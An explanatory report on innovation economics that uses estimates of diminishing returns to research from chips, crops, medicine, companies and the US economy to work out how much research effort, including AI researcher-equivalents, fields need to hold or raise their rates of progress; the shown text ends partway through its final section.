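# How differences between fields in the returns to research change the AI research labor they need

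## What do "rate of progress", "returns to research" and "AI researcher-equivalent" mean?

Economists who study innovation try to measure how much research it takes to advance a technology. In most fields with good records, that amount rises as the technology advances, so keeping the same pace of improvement takes more research every decade. Until recently, people did nearly all of the extra work, as universities and companies hired more scientists and engineers and built larger laboratories. AI systems are now another possible source of research labor. Estimates that economists made to settle disputes about growth theory can therefore also be used to work out how much labor AI would have to add in a particular field to hold its rate of progress steady, double it, or raise it further.

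The calculation is short, but it runs on a few quantities whose names sound alike.

### Progress as productivity times effort

The starting point is a piece of bookkeeping. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

The rate of progress, g, is the yearly proportional growth of A, a measure of what a field achieves, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. For a whole economy, A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Research effort, S, is the amount of research being done. Research productivity is defined as g divided by S, or roughly the growth per researcher.

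Most records of research show how much was spent, not how many people worked on it. A company's reported spending on research and development (R&D) covers machines and materials as well as salaries. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average pay of skilled workers, measured as the income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives research effort as the number of such workers the budget could have hired. A laboratory that spends $50 million in a year when the skilled wage is $100,000 has a research effort of 500, whether it employs 500 people or employs 250 and spends the rest on equipment.

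Budgets are adjusted for wages rather than consumer prices because wages rise as an economy's technology improves. If budgets were adjusted only for inflation, a laboratory that kept the same number of staff for thirty years would seem to have expanded. Pay also varies with talent, so when a field grows by hiring weaker researchers at lower salaries, each recruit adds less to S than an existing researcher does.

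Computer chips give the best-known example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts this into a growth rate with the "rule of 70": 70 divided by the doubling time in years gives the percentage growth per year, here 35%. (This is a continuously compounded rate. Someone who compared each year's chips with the previous year's would find a rise of about 41%.)

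Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind that growth using the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), likewise reports that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and density would have been doubling roughly every forty days by 2014.

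The exact factor depends on whose research is counted, because companies such as IBM and Samsung do much besides making processors. Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader measures of the industry's research spending and found rises from 8-fold to 26-fold. They also assumed a constant growth rate of 35% instead of measuring growth decade by decade. This assumption is cautious because any slowdown in Moore's law would mean that research productivity had fallen even further.

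### The law of motion

An identity that describes the past is not enough to answer a what-if question. For example, we can't tell from the 18-fold rise in effort how fast chips would have improved with twice as many engineers in 1990, because the extra engineers might also have changed research productivity. To answer that, we would need a theory of what raises or lowers research productivity.

The usual theory goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time predicted "scale effects", meaning that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted them. The modified model that Jones put forward contains a law of motion, an equation that gives the speed at which a quantity changes from the state it is in now. In today's notation it reads:

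g = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

- g is the rate of progress and S is research effort, as in the identity.
- A is the level the field has already reached, such as today's chip density.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. It depends on the units of A and S and has no interest of its own.
- β (beta) measures diminishing returns over time: the percentage by which research productivity falls, at a given level of effort, when A rises by one percent.
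- λ (lambda) measures returns to parallel effort: the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort at a given moment rises by one percent.

Jones wrote the equation for the TFP of whole economies. Economists have since applied it to single technologies, including computing hardware, crops and medicine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). Older competing models are special cases of it. For example, with β at 0 and λ at 1, research productivity never changes and a fixed number of researchers can keep a field growing at a fixed rate forever, which was clearly not true of the chip industry.

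In practice, β reflects people's tendency to make the easier discoveries first. Jones (2005), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Old discoveries also help people make new ones, and β measures the net effect. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time A doubles. It drops by 29% if β is 0.5 and by 75% if β is 2.

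*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter on the economics of innovation, gives an example that corresponds to a β of exactly 1. Cooks invent one new recipe a year. That is 10% growth when the world has 10 recipes and 1% when it has 100, even though the cooks have not become worse at inventing recipes. The essay uses the example to raise the objection that research may never have gotten harder, and that economists may have been wrong to expect steady percentage growth from steady effort. It replies that the growth models being tested did predict steady percentage growth, because researchers' equipment improves along with the economy, and that people have come to expect such growth of their computers and incomes anyway.

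I find no way around the convention, and it has a consequence: "harder" here always means harder *per percent of improvement*.

Jones (2021) makes this point in an older notation, where φ = 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, the same research effort adds more transistors or bushels each year than it used to, but the percentage gain is smaller. When β exceeds 1, the absolute gain shrinks as well.

β measures how steeply research productivity falls as A rises, not how fast it falls per year. In a fast-moving field, A rises quickly, so research productivity can fall steeply from one year to the next even if β is small, as it does in chips.

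λ concerns what happens when more people work at the same time. Two teams that do not know of each other may solve the same problem, and the field then gains one result for the price of two. With λ at 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress at once. At 0.75 it raises progress by a factor of about 1.7, and ten times the effort gives less than six times the progress.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because dividing by wages already gives less weight to weaker recruits and partly because economists do not agree on any other value. When they repeated the analysis with a λ of 0.75, research productivity still fell in nearly every case. They also say that duplication probably does more harm when a field doubles its research within a year than over decades. Their data come from fields that grew over decades, but AI labor might arrive much faster, which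 would make a λ of 1 harder to defend.

Erdil and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. These are not financial returns. When output A and research effort S each grow at a constant rate, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4% a year, output grows by 2% a year.

Different fields can have the same r. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 and another with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 both have an r of 0.5, so their growth rates would be the same in steady growth. But if research effort doubled overnight, the rate of progress would double in the first field and rise by only 41% in the second. The first field's larger boost would also fade faster with each percent of advance, because its β is higher. So r is enough for questions about steady growth, but predicting the effect of a sudden surge of effort requires knowing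 λ and β separately.

### AI researcher-equivalents

The law of motion doesn't distinguish between research done by humans and by AI systems, so S has to measure both in the same unit. An AI researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that adds as much to a field's research effort as one average human researcher in that field. If a field has the effort of 10,000 researchers and needs that of 15,000, AI must supply 5,000 researcher-equivalents.

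An AI researcher-equivalent measures an amount of research labor, much as horsepower measures an engine's power. One running copy of a model may be worth many researcher-equivalents or a small fraction of one. It can work through the night and read faster than any person, but it may be unable to run a field trial or may need a human to check each result.

Published counts of AI workers usually measure something other than researcher-equivalents. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates a number of "human-equivalent digital workers", but only for tasks that AI systems can already perform. It treats how far AI is from fully replacing human workers as a separate question. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the buildout of AI computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That is a count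 of running copies, and converting it to researcher-equivalents requires further assumptions about what each copy can do.

λ already accounts for duplicated work across all of S, human and AI together. If copies of one model are so alike that they repeat each other's work more than human teams do, only the extra duplication should raise the number of copies per researcher-equivalent, because including all of it in the conversion would count some duplication twice.

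S comes from total R&D spending, so its historical growth reflects spending on laboratories and instruments as well as people. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software, where computing power for experiments may drive progress alongside the programmers. A field that gained a lot of AI labor but no new equipment might therefore advance less than the formula predicts.

Suppose the number of human researchers in a field stays constant and AI supplies all the additional effort. The AI labor needed then depends partly on the field's β, which measures how much harder each percent of progress becomes. Estimates of β range from about 0.2 for chip density to about 7 for one measure of corn research, a 36-fold spread. The labor needed also depends on how far the field is to advance, and chip density has grown far faster than corn yields. The spread in AI labor could therefore be much narrower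 or much wider than the spread in β, depending on the rate of progress assumed for each field.

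## How does a returns estimate become a required amount of research effort?

The required research effort depends on whether the goal is to keep a field's present rate of progress, raise that rate, or reach a particular level of output. The effort for each goal follows from the law of motion, g = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ. The examples use an invented field with 1,000 researchers, a rate of progress of 2% a year, a β of 3 and a λ of 1.

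It helps to rewrite the law in terms of growth rates. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. So A^(−β) shrinks at β·g a year. If research effort grows at a rate s, S^λ grows at λ·s a year. The constant θ does not grow at all. Therefore:

growth rate of g = λ·s − β·g

A field progresses faster with more research effort and more slowly as it advances. In the invented field, a year of progress makes research about 3 × 2% = 6% less productive. With continuous compounding, as for chips, growth of 6% a year multiplies a quantity by e^0.6, or 1.82, over ten years.

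### Keeping the same number of researchers

If the field stays at 1,000 researchers, s is zero and the rate of progress falls by a fraction β·g each year. This decline is 6% a year at first and slows as g shrinks.

The easiest way to follow this is to track 1/g, which starts at 1/0.02 = 50. Since g falls at the rate β·g, 1/g rises at the same rate, and β·g times 1/g is just β. So 1/g goes up by exactly 3 every year. Turning it over again gives

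g(t) = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t)

where g0 is the rate at the start. After ten years 1/g is 80 and the rate of progress is 1.25%. It reaches 1% after about 17 years and 0.5% after 50. λ doesn't appear in the formula because effort never changes.

The matching formula for output is A(t)/A0 = (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β). After 50 years, output in the invented field is 59% above its starting level. If output had kept growing at 2% a year, it would have risen by 172%.

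Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied this family of paths and called β the "damping coefficient". When β is 1, output grows linearly. When β is above 1, output grows by less each year but still increases without limit. They argued against a habit among economists of treating all growth slower than exponential as stagnation.

They also point out that the formula can't extend backward indefinitely. In the invented field, it puts output at zero less than 17 years before the start. They suggest that a law of this kind may hold only for a particular period of history. For the same reason, a β that fits forty years of records may not fit the next forty.

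### Holding the rate of progress

For g to stay constant, its growth rate must be zero, so λ·s has to equal β·g:

s = β·g/λ = g/r

The invented field must expand its research effort by 6% a year, which means doubling it about every 11.6 years. The required-effort factor, meaning effort at the end of a period divided by effort at its start, is after T years

exp(β·g·T/λ)

This comes to 1.82 after ten years, 3.32 after twenty and 6.05 after thirty. If the field keeps its 1,000 human researchers, AI has to supply 822 researcher-equivalents by year ten and about 2,300 by year twenty.

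We can check this without the growth-rate equation. Ten years of 2% growth raise output by a factor of 1.221. With a β of 3, research productivity falls by the cube of that factor, or 1.82, so effort has to rise by the same factor to make up for it.

Bloom and colleagues use the version of the formula with λ set to 1. They estimate that the research effort needed to keep the United States economy growing at a steady rate doubles every 13 years. Jones instead uses the formula to calculate the rate of progress from the growth in researchers. In the long run the number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population, so population growth limits steady progress. If the invented field could add only 1% more researchers a year, its rate of progress would settle at a third of a percent a year.

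If a field has been growing steadily, its research effort has already been growing at g/r, so continuing that growth requires effort to keep growing at the same rate. That rate can be measured from past effort without knowing β or λ. The formula is more useful when a field's past growth was uneven, or when people want the field to grow at a different rate.

### Raising it

Suppose the field is to progress at 4% a year instead of 2%. On the first day A has not moved, so only effort can raise the rate. S^λ has to double, which means multiplying S by 2^(1/λ). From then on the field advances twice as fast, research productivity falls twice as fast, and effort has to grow at 2·β·g/λ a year to keep up. Together:

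required-effort factor = 2^(1/λ) · exp(2·β·g·T/λ)

The invented field needs 2,000 researchers at once and about 6,640 after ten years.

A large, one-time addition of AI labor speeds up a field's progress only temporarily. Suppose the invented field doubles its effort overnight and then goes back to expanding it by 6% a year. Progress jumps to 4% a year and then slides back toward 2%. Jones gives a formula for the time it takes half of such a boost to fade. For a doubling, it reduces to ln(1.5)/(β·g), which is just under seven years here. With a β of 0.2 and the same 2% starting rate, it would be about a century, so in a field with very weak diminishing returns the boost is nearly permanent.

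For a speed-up by any factor m, the same two steps give

required-effort factor = m^(1/λ) · exp(m·β·g·T/λ)

The table applies this to the invented field.

| Speed-up (m) | Rate of progress | Jump in effort on day one | Growth of effort afterward | Required-effort factor after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | none | 6% a year | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4% | 2-fold | 12% a year | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 3-fold | 18% a year | 18 |
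| 5 | 10% | 5-fold | 30% a year | 100 |
| 10 | 20% | 10-fold | 60% a year | about 4,000 |

The last column rises so steeply because m is in the exponent. But the rows represent different amounts of progress. Ten years at ten times the speed take the field as far as a century at the old speed, and most of the 4,000-fold increase reflects how hard research has become by the time the field gets that far.

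It is fairer to compare the fields after the same total growth in output. Ten years at 4% and twenty years at 2% both raise output by 49%. At that point the faster field needs 6.64 times its original effort, and the slower one needs exactly half that, 3.32 times. The exponential part of the formula depends on how much the field's output has grown. The factor m^(1/λ) is the multiple by which effort must rise to achieve the same growth at a faster rate.

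### Why λ matters for a speed-up

Holding the rate depends only on the product β·g/λ. Once m exceeds 1, λ also enters on its own through the initial jump.

A second invented field also progresses at 2% a year but has a β of 1.5 and a λ of 0.5. Its β·g/λ is 6%, as in the first field, so both need the same growth in effort to hold their rates of progress. Doubling the rate, however, immediately requires four times the present effort in the second field and twice the present effort in the first. After ten years at the doubled rate, the second field needs 13.3 times its present effort and the first needs 6.6 times. A tenfold speed-up immediately requires 100 times the present effort in the second field and 10 times in the first, and after ten years the second field needs about 40,000 times its present effort.

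Historical data may not be enough to tell these two fields apart. Erdil and colleagues explain that if output and effort have both grown exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, so a statistical fit can recover the ratio of λ to β but neither one separately. An economist who assumes that λ is 1 might estimate β at 3, while one who assumes that λ is 0.5 would estimate β at 1.5 from the same data. They would agree on the effort needed to hold the rate of progress steady, but their estimates of the effort needed to speed it up by a factor of m would differ by a factor of m.

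The two parts of the formula may also need different values of λ. If duplication is worse in a sudden expansion, as Bloom and colleagues expect, the jump should be calculated with a lower, short-run λ. With a short-run λ of 0.5, the first invented field would also need four times its effort on day one, though some of this extra effort should become unnecessary as the new teams found separate things to work on. Bloom and colleagues also mention that λ might exceed 1 because researchers gain from having more colleagues, in which case doubling the rate of progress would take less than twice the effort.

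### Reaching a fixed gain

Sometimes the goal is a certain amount of progress rather than a rate, such as doubling a crop's yield, no matter how long it takes. Calculating the required research then means adding up effort over time.

Multiplying both sides of the law of motion by A^β gives A^β·g = θ·S^λ. Since g is the yearly change in A divided by A, the left side equals A^(β−1) times the yearly change in A, which is the yearly change in A^β/β. So A^β rises by β·θ·S^λ each year, whatever level the field has reached. Erdil and colleagues get the same result by separating variables and integrating.

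When λ is 1 and β is 3, A can be pictured as the side length of a cube. Every researcher adds the same volume each year, so research measured by volume stays equally productive. But people care about the length of the sides, and a given added volume lengthens them less as the cube grows.

Today's values fix the unknown constant, because θ·S0 = g0·A0^β. Substituting this in gives the total effort needed to go from A0 to A1, expressed in years of the field's current effort:

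years of current effort = ((A1/A0)^β − 1) / (β·g0)

In the invented field, doubling output takes (8 − 1)/0.06, or about 117 years of research at the current level of effort. With 1,000 researchers, that is 117,000 researcher-years. The next doubling takes eight times as much, about 930 years. A 10% improvement takes only 5.5 years, little more than the 4.8 years it would take if research did not get harder. The effort required therefore depends much more on β for large gains than for small ones.

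When λ is 1, the field can spread this total over any schedule. A staff of 1,000 would double output in 117 years, and a staff of 10,000 in just under 12. A staff that starts at 1,000 and grows by 6% a year would do it in about 35 years, which is how long output takes to double at a steady 2% a year.

When λ is below 1, the schedule matters because effort accumulates as S^λ rather than S. If λ were 0.5 in the invented field, with β still at 3, finishing in a tenth of the time would take 100 times the staff, and therefore ten times as many researcher-years. AI labor concentrated in a short period would therefore produce less progress per researcher-equivalent than the same amount spread over decades.

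### Changing the units

These formulas use the current rate of progress in place of θ, so switching from pounds to kilograms doesn't change them.

Other changes of measure do affect β. Suppose one engineer measures a field's output as A and another prefers B = A^k. B grows k times as fast as A. Substituting into the law of motion:

growth rate of B = k·g = k·θ·A^(−β)·S^λ = k·θ·B^(−β/k)·S^λ

So β becomes β/k, the rate of progress becomes k·g, and their product is unchanged. λ stays as it was.

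Chips show how arbitrary the choice of measure can be. Moore's law counts transistors on a chip, but an engineer could instead count transistors along a line across it. If the chip's size stays the same, the second number is the square root of the first, so k is one half. Measured progress drops from 35% to 17.5% a year and β rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The actual research effort is unchanged, and the growth in effort needed to keep progress at a constant rate is 7% a year by either count.

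The same holds for the other formulas. Doubling the rate of A also doubles the rate of B. For a fixed gain, one has to convert the target along with the measure, since doubling A means quadrupling A². The two engineers will then agree on the number of researcher-years.

β alone therefore can't rank fields by the effort they need to hold their own rates of progress. A field with a β of 6 that advances by 1% a year needs 6% more effort each year. So does a field with a β of 0.3 that advances by 20%. Setting the same rate for every field doesn't remove the difficulty, because 2% more corn per acre and 2% more transistors per chip are the same only in arithmetic.

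The problem is worse for the economy as a whole, because nobody counts ideas directly. In Jones's model, productivity depends on the stock of ideas raised to a power, σ (sigma), so TFP growth measures the growth of ideas only if σ is 1. If σ were 2, ideas would grow half as fast as TFP, and a β of 3 for TFP would correspond to a β of 6 for ideas. Long-run growth depends only on λσ/β, which is the same whether β is measured for TFP or for ideas.

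Raising the output measure to a power is harmless, but taking its logarithm or exponential is not. Chess programs, for example, have Elo ratings, a points scale on which equal gaps mean equal odds of winning. A steady gain of 50 points a year is a shrinking percentage of a rising total, so an analyst who put raw Elo into the law of motion would see a slowdown that may come entirely from the scale. Erdil and colleagues instead convert points into computing efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling. Their rule is to choose the measure for which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in output.

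That rule does not always determine which transformation to use. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a roughly constant 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and it isn't obvious how to transform it for the formula, or whether to transform it at all. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved and report no β for it, on the grounds that the value would depend on the units.

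### When β is negative

A negative β means that research gets easier as a field advances. The formulas still work. If the invented field had a β of −1 and everything else stayed the same, it could hold its 2% rate while cutting its effort by 2% a year. After ten years, 819 researchers would do what 1,000 did before, and the field would need no AI labor to keep its pace.

If it keeps all 1,000, progress speeds up by itself, to 4% after 25 years and 10% after 40. At year 50 the denominator of g0/(1 + β·g0·t) reaches zero and output becomes infinite. Groth and colleagues conclude that a negative β can only describe a temporary phase. That seems right for any physical quantity, and it limits how far ahead anyone should project such an estimate.

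Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this behavior, in which the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed, "self-sustaining acceleration." In the law of motion as written here, growth accelerates only when β is below zero. When β is zero, growth is exponential, and when β is above zero, the growth rate falls toward zero. They add that β can change, so acceleration at one time doesn't guarantee acceleration later. They also describe another route to acceleration, in which better AI systems do more of the research on AI. Effort then rises with output, so a field can accelerate even if its β is positive.

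Some estimates of β are negative, but the choice of data can produce this result. For cotton, Bloom and colleagues find a β of −0.9 when they count research on crop protection and 2.5 when they count only research on seeds. Their medical data seem to show a real change over time. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial dropped from more than eight to just over one. A planner in 1985 who projected the previous decade forward would have expected cancer research to need fewer people each year.

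## How much do the estimates differ from field to field?

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity's yearly decline varies much less between fields than β does. Most of the declines are between about 3% and 10%, even for fields with very different β values, such as computer chips and corn.

They looked at single fields to answer an objection to the national figures. As an economy grows, companies make more kinds of products. If researchers spread out over those products, their total number could rise sharply while the number working on each stayed the same. Research productivity would then appear to fall in national data even if it had not changed for any product. Following one product at a time avoids this problem.

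Slides from March 2018 show that Bloom and colleagues considered several other technologies, including solar panels, airplane speed and genome sequencing, but left them out because they could not measure the research behind them. The fields that have a β are therefore the well-documented ones, and they may not be typical.

Since research productivity falls by β·g a year, β is that yearly fall divided by g, the yearly growth of output. The table gives the estimates from the 2017 working paper, all with λ set to 1. For every case except chips, the output column comes from dividing the yearly fall by β.

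| Case | Years | Growth of research effort per year | Growth of output per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.3% | 1.6% | 5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 7.8% | 1.4% | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 4.5 |
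| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 7.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.8 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 5.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.3% | 1.4% | rose 1.3% | −0.9 |
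| Companies, by sales | three decades | 6.7% | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| Companies, by market value | three decades | 5.6% | 10% | 9.2% | 0.9 |
| Companies, by employment | three decades | 6.9% | 8% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| Companies, by sales per employee | three decades | 2.4% | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |

### The whole economy

For the economy, output is measured as TFP, and its growth is averaged by decade. Research effort is based on investment in "intellectual property products", a category in the national accounts. Most of this is R&D, but it also includes spending on software, music, books and films.

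Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because TFP growth itself slowed by a factor of just under two. Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, partly because TFP growth recovered in the 1990s. The decline since the 1980s was about 2.5% a year, half the long-run average.

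The estimate also changed between versions. The working paper's summary table has a yearly fall of 5.3% and a β of 3.4, although its text gives the fall as 5.1%. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the published version's analysis with wages rising one percentage point a year faster, in case the average graduate had become less talented as more people went to college. This lowers the growth of research effort by one point, giving a fall of 4.1% and a β of 2.5. Undoing the adjustment gives the published version's main estimate, a fall of 5.1% and a β of 3.1.

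The same appendix has a second estimate for chips, covering 1975 to 2011, that uses the semiconductor industry's TFP as output instead of the number of transistors on a chip. Undoing the wage adjustment gives a yearly fall of 5.6% and a β of about 0.4. This β is twice the value for transistor counts but well below the value for any crop with a positive β.

### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measured crop output as the harvest per acre planted on American farms. They smoothed the yearly figures to remove the effects of bad weather, then measured growth over five-year periods. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They measured research effort as public and private R&D spending in the United States and counted it in two ways, so each crop has two values. The narrow count covers only work on the seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad count adds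 crop protection, mainly herbicides and pesticides.

Research effort on corn seeds rose 23-fold over the forty years, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start. For wheat, effort rose sixfold and yield growth fell by nearly half. Soybean yield growth increased slightly.

A change in the growth rate of yields can strongly affect β, as it does for cotton. Cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast in 2009 as in 1969. Research effort on cotton seeds, the narrow measure, rose more than tenfold over that period, so research productivity still fell, but only 3.8-fold. By the broad measure, effort rose only 1.7-fold, less than yield growth did, so research productivity rose and β was negative. Yields also depend on pests and on what farmers put into the soil, so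 research may not explain all of the faster growth.

For farming as a whole, the published version uses the TFP of American agriculture. Its appendix implies a β of about 2.2 when effort is measured by American research from 1970 to 2007, and about 3.3 when it is measured by worldwide research from 1980 to 2010. Both are lower than most of the values for single crops.

### Why medicine has no β

Bloom and colleagues measured medical research in two ways. The first measures output as the number of new molecular entities (drugs with a new active substance) that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year from 1970 to 2015. Drug companies' research effort grew by 6% a year, and approvals per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year. That ratio had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the total fall was about 5-fold.

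Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so they also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. For each disease, they multiplied the share of deaths it causes by the years of life lost in an average death from it and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measured effort by the number of scientific publications about the disease, or by the number that report clinical trials. The figures cover 1975 to 2006 for cancer and 1968 to 2011 for heart disease.

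| Disease | Fall in research productivity per year, all publications | Fall per year, clinical trials only |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| Heart disease | 3.7% | 7.2% |

(The working paper's summary table has 5.7% for cancer trials and 6.1% for breast cancer publications, but these do not match the total declines it reports.)

These outputs are amounts, such as years saved or drugs approved, and medicine has no obvious total to take a percentage of. American life expectancy at birth has risen steadily by roughly a quarter of a percent a year. Life expectancy at 65, the number of years a 65-year-old can still expect to live, has gained only half as many years, but because the total is much smaller, its growth is about half a percent a year. If medical research productivity were falling by 5% a year, β would be about 20 using the first measure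 and about 10 using the second.

The yearly falls don't have this problem. A fall of 5% a year means that researchers must expand their effort by about 5% a year to keep saving the same number of years of life annually. Medicine can therefore be compared with chips and crops on the speed of the fall, although its target is a constant amount of progress rather than a constant percentage.

### Companies

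Chips, crops and diseases are a small part of all research, so Bloom and colleagues also used the accounts of publicly traded US companies. They started with 15,128 companies that had reported R&D spending since 1980. The main results include only companies that appeared in at least two consecutive decades and grew in each. With growth measured by sales, this left 1,712 companies over two decades, 469 over three and 149 over four.

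Researchers can't count a company's ideas directly, so they measure growth in its sales, market value or employment instead. In many economic models, a company that innovates sells more and hires more people, but its sales per employee stay close to those of its competitors. Bloom and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the first three measures and use sales per employee as a check.

Research productivity fell in every sample, by 4.2% to 14.5% a year, with an average of about 9%. In an earlier draft, Bloom and colleagues put the average at 12%.

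Individual companies differed widely. Research productivity, measured by sales, rose at 22% of companies in the two-decade sample, 12% in the three-decade sample and 15% in the four-decade sample. In each sample, fewer than 5% of companies had research productivity that changed by less than 1% a year in either direction. A β of 1.1 is therefore an average over companies with very different records, and it would be a poor estimate for any one of them.

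Intel is an extreme case. In 1971 it did only 0.4% of the chip industry's research. By 2014 its research effort had grown 347-fold on a narrow count, compared with 18-fold for the industry. Comparing Intel's effort alone with Moore's law gives a 13.6% annual fall in research productivity, twice the industry's rate, mostly because Intel grew from a small company into a large one.

The company results are weaker evidence than the crop and chip results. A company can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival, with no advance in technology. Growth also tends to slow as companies mature, which would look like falling research productivity even if research had not become any harder. Leaving out decades in which a company shrank could bias the result too. Bloom and colleagues tested this by keeping companies with weak or negative growth and counting their growth as 1% a year. Research productivity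 still fell by 10.3% a year, compared with 11.1% originally, so leaving out those decades doesn't explain the result.

### The semiconductor puzzle

Chips have the lowest positive β of all, even though research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, which gives a β of 0.2. In the economy, it fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only 1.5%, which gives a β above 3.

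They attribute the speed of the fall in research productivity to the growth of research effort, which companies kept expanding because so many industries wanted better chips. A β of 0.2 implies that if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, research productivity would have fallen about 4-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold. Chip density would still have been growing, but only by about 9% a year.

Their own figures show research effort growing by nearly 8% a year for corn and soybean seeds and 6.8% for chips, which contradicts their further claim that research grew faster in semiconductors than anywhere else in the economy. Yet corn yields grew by only 1.4% a year, and that growth was slowing. Rapidly growing effort can explain why research productivity fell quickly in both chips and corn, but the low β is needed to explain why only chips made rapid progress.

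### Two very different spreads

If we leave out the companies and the negative value for cotton, nine estimates remain. Among these, β varies 36-fold, while the yearly fall in research productivity varies only threefold, from 3.3% for wheat to 9.9% for corn.

Most of the 36-fold gap in β between corn and chips comes from differences in output growth. Chip density grew about 25 times as fast as corn yields, and research productivity fell about 1.5 times as fast in corn as in chips. Multiplying these two ratios gives nearly all of the gap.

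When a field progresses at a constant rate, its research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as its research effort rises, whatever β is. The yearly falls are close together because effort can't grow at wildly different rates for decades. At 20% a year, compounded continuously, a field would have almost 3,000 times as many researchers after forty years. In the nine estimates, effort grew by between 1.7% and 7.9% a year. The yearly falls therefore depend heavily on how fast governments and companies expanded research, and they are a poor measure of how difficult a field is.

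The 36-fold spread in β depends on including chips. Without them, the positive values for the economy and the crops run from 2.5 to 7.2, a spread of slightly less than threefold. With chips included, the spread halves if chip output is measured by the industry's TFP, because β for chips is then 0.4.

The spread in β matters most when a field grows at a different rate than it has in the past. If corn yields grew as fast as chip density, corn research, with a β of 7.2, would lose more than 90% of its productivity every year, compared with about 7% for chip research.

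## How much research labor does each field then need?

If we leave out companies, medicine and the odd result for cotton, research productivity falls by between 3.3% a year (wheat) and 9.9% a year (corn). It falls by 5.1% a year for the US economy and 6.8% for computer chips. These four rates are enough to work out how much research each area would need to meet a given target.

The two crop estimates are far apart partly because the wheat estimate includes crop protection and the corn estimate covers only seeds. With crop protection included, corn's yearly fall would be 6.2%, between the falls for the economy and for chips. This report therefore uses "wheat" and "corn" as labels for the mild and severe ends of the evidence, and the gap between them is little evidence of a difference between the two plants.

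For the economy, the calculations use the β estimate of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 instead of the slightly higher one in the working paper. The other three estimates are the same in both versions.

### Effort at the end of each period

With λ set to 1, the required-effort factor for a speed-up of m lasting T years is

m · exp(m · d · T)

where d is the yearly fall in research productivity at the field's usual pace, or β·g. To double the pace of chip progress for ten years, for example, the industry would need 2 · exp(2 × 0.068 × 10), or 7.8 times its present effort by the end. The last column of the table uses the formula for a fixed gain and shows how many years of research at today's level of effort it would take to double output.

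| Field | Yearly fall in productivity | Hold pace, 10 years | Hold pace, 30 years | Double pace, 10 years | Double pace, 30 years | Tenfold pace, 10 years | Years of current effort to double output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.3% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 270 | 360 |
| US economy | 5.1% | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 43 | 1,600 | 150 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 2.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 118 | 9,000 | 2 |
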